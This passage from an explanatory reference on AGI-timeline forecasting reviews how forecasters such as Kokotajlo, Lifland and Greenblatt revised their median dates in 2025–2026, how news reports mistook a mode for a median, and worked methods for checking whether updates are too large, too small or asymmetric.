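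The same pattern appeared in sports betting and stock options, where prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close. AGI forecasts are about distant outcomes, and most AI news is weak evidence, so people who follow the news daily are likely to change their forecasts too often. Saving up minor results and updating on them together once a quarter would help. After a major surprise, people are more likely to update too little.

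### The AI Futures Project's dates, 2025–2026

The AI Futures Project has published enough revisions to examine as a series. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, by which they mean TED-AI or something close to it. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that they reported in April 2026:

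| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | *AI 2027* and its timelines model |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a conversation with Greenblatt. Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI was slowing developers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: slower progress than in the scenario. Lifland: early results from the rebuilt model |
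| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The rebuilt model, with adjustments |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons, and impressive new models |

In August the dates for AC moved earlier again, from mid-2028 to November 2027 for Kokotajlo and from mid-2030 to January 2030 for Lifland. After METR's report in November, Lifland and colleagues said that SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

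Kokotajlo thus made three revisions toward later dates, followed by three toward earlier ones. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, six revisions would change direction at most once 19% of the time, so this pattern is only weak evidence that each revision was too small and the next had to continue in the same direction. The movement test doesn't apply to these dates because they are medians.

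A reader can get closer to a proper test by converting the medians into probabilities for a fixed date. In December 2025, Lifland gave AC a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 50% chance by mid-2032. A straight line between those points gives about 30% by January 2030. By August 2026, Lifland gave 50% for January 2030. The 10% date had hardly moved, so almost all of the change was in the years after 2027. Some of the difference may come from the group's stated condition in August that nothing deliberately slows AI development. A log should record when a definition changes, so that readers don't mistake the effect for a change of mind.

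The reasons for the revisions are more informative than the dates. Rebuilding the model caused most of the move to later dates in 2025, while the moves to earlier dates in 2026 came mostly from new evidence. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that the rebuilt model clashed with his intuition that AC was no more than five years away, and that he was mostly going with the model (AI Futures Project). New evidence in 2026 then moved him back toward his intuition. One case doesn't show that intuition is more reliable than the model, but because he recorded both, he can check which does better over time.

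Lifland's older forecasts contain a clearer warning sign. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median moved earlier five times, from 2060 to 2031. Lifland attributed the 2024 move, from 2038 to 2035, at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. That update was sensible if those people had good arguments. But anyone who expects to change their mind because of new colleagues should ask for the colleagues' reasons first, and either update immediately or be ready to resist the social pressure.

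### When a mode becomes a median

News reports misrepresented the group's revisions. In early 2026, *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". According to the AI Futures Project, it and several other outlets compared the year previously considered most likely, 2027, with a newer figure based on median estimates. Some also presented results based on Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030.

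Comparing a mode with a median can make an unchanged forecast look delayed. In the invented forecast at the start of this reference, the most likely year was 2029 and the median was late in 2031. A journalist who reported the mode one year and the median the next would announce a delay of more than two years. The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame, because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. Forecasters can prevent the problem by publishing the same two or three percentiles every time.

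### Greenblatt's revision and its reversal

Greenblatt's forecasts are easier to test because they give probabilities for fixed dates. In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, Greenblatt revised the forecast for full automation of AI research:

| Period of arrival | Forecast at the start of 2025 | Forecast in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 30% |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% |

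The main reason was that automation before 2029 would probably require AI to complete month-long tasks with 80% success by the start of 2028. To reach that, the time horizon would have to double every 96 days, while Greenblatt expected it to double every 170 days. Greenblatt thought there was a reasonable but weaker argument for moving the other way, because another year of steady progress made it safer to extrapolate the trend to 2033. One reader asked whether the revision relied too much on a single model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap rather than impressive.

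By spring 2026 Greenblatt's probability of full automation before 2029 was back up to about 26%. Several models in a row had beaten expectations, and AIs were completing software projects that would take people months or years, if the results were easy to check. The first revision was equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 0.53 and the second to a ratio of 2, so they nearly canceled out.

The path from 25% to 15% to 26% has a movement of 0.022, while uncertainty rose by 0.005. Taken alone, this is very weak evidence of overreaction, because a forecast that starts at 25% has an expected total movement of 0.19 by the time the answer is known. Greenblatt also called the new estimates "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning they might change with further thought. If that instability amounts to five points, it would account for nearly half of the movement.

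### Whether people update more readily toward short timelines

After METR's November report, some people posted that the findings made them feel physically ill, and Tadepalli complained that people's updates were "suspiciously asymmetric". He regards OpenAI's survey and Google DeepMind's recovery as evidence against a large effect of AI on research, which gives forecasters a way to check for asymmetry. A forecaster who moved their timeline by years because of METR's report, and not at all because of the other two, should be able to explain the difference.

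However, a small update can justify a strong emotional reaction. Someone whose probability of superintelligence next year rises from 10% to 20% has good reason to be alarmed, but that change requires a likelihood ratio of only 2.25.

A few days before Tadepalli's post, Mowshowitz had offered another explanation, that many people were making updates they should have made months before. Todd's finding that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress over 18 months supports this. If Mowshowitz was right, the latest revisions were reasonable, but the earlier ones were too small, so an observer could have predicted the direction of the next one. He also worried about overreaction, especially among people who had started to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

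The forecasters with the best public records don't fit the charge well. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt all moved to later dates in 2025, and the AI Futures Project subtitled its April 2026 update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" But people who publish their forecasts regularly may be more careful than those who only react to the news.

Opinion more broadly seems to swing too far both ways. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes preparing a video on why timelines had lengthened, then seeing opinion reverse as the video was nearly finished. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade. Two months later he compared them to a powerful alien tool. GPT-5 had been on trend when the public judged it a flop, and the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising at about the same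 fast rate since September 2024. Karpathy was responding to real improvements in coding agents, but general opinion changed far more than the trend in capabilities.

Updates can also be asymmetric for a good reason. Greenblatt's timelines are long partly because many separate things could each cause a long delay. Suppose there is a 30% chance that some obstacle rules out AGI by 2030, and an 80% chance of AGI by then if the obstacle doesn't exist. The forecast starts at 0.7 × 80%, or 56%. Learning that the obstacle doesn't exist (a 70% chance) would raise the forecast to 80%, and learning that it does (a 30% chance) would lower it to zero. With several such obstacles, most news would shorten timelines, but the rarer news that an obstacle is real would lengthen them by much more.

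Forecasters can check themselves for asymmetry by writing down, before a report comes out, what they would believe after each possible result. Take someone who gives SAR a 40% chance by the end of 2027 and is waiting for an estimate of how much AI research has sped up:

| Result | Chance of this result | Forecast afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Large speed-up | 30% | 60% |
| Moderate speed-up | 50% | 40% |
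| Little or none | 20% | ? |

The average has to be 40%, so the missing number is

(40% − 0.3 × 60% − 0.5 × 40%) / 0.2 = 10%.

A forecaster who would go up to 60% after a large speed-up has to be willing to go down to 10% after little or no speed-up. If 10% seems far too low, at least one of the other numbers is wrong, and the forecaster can correct it before learning the result.
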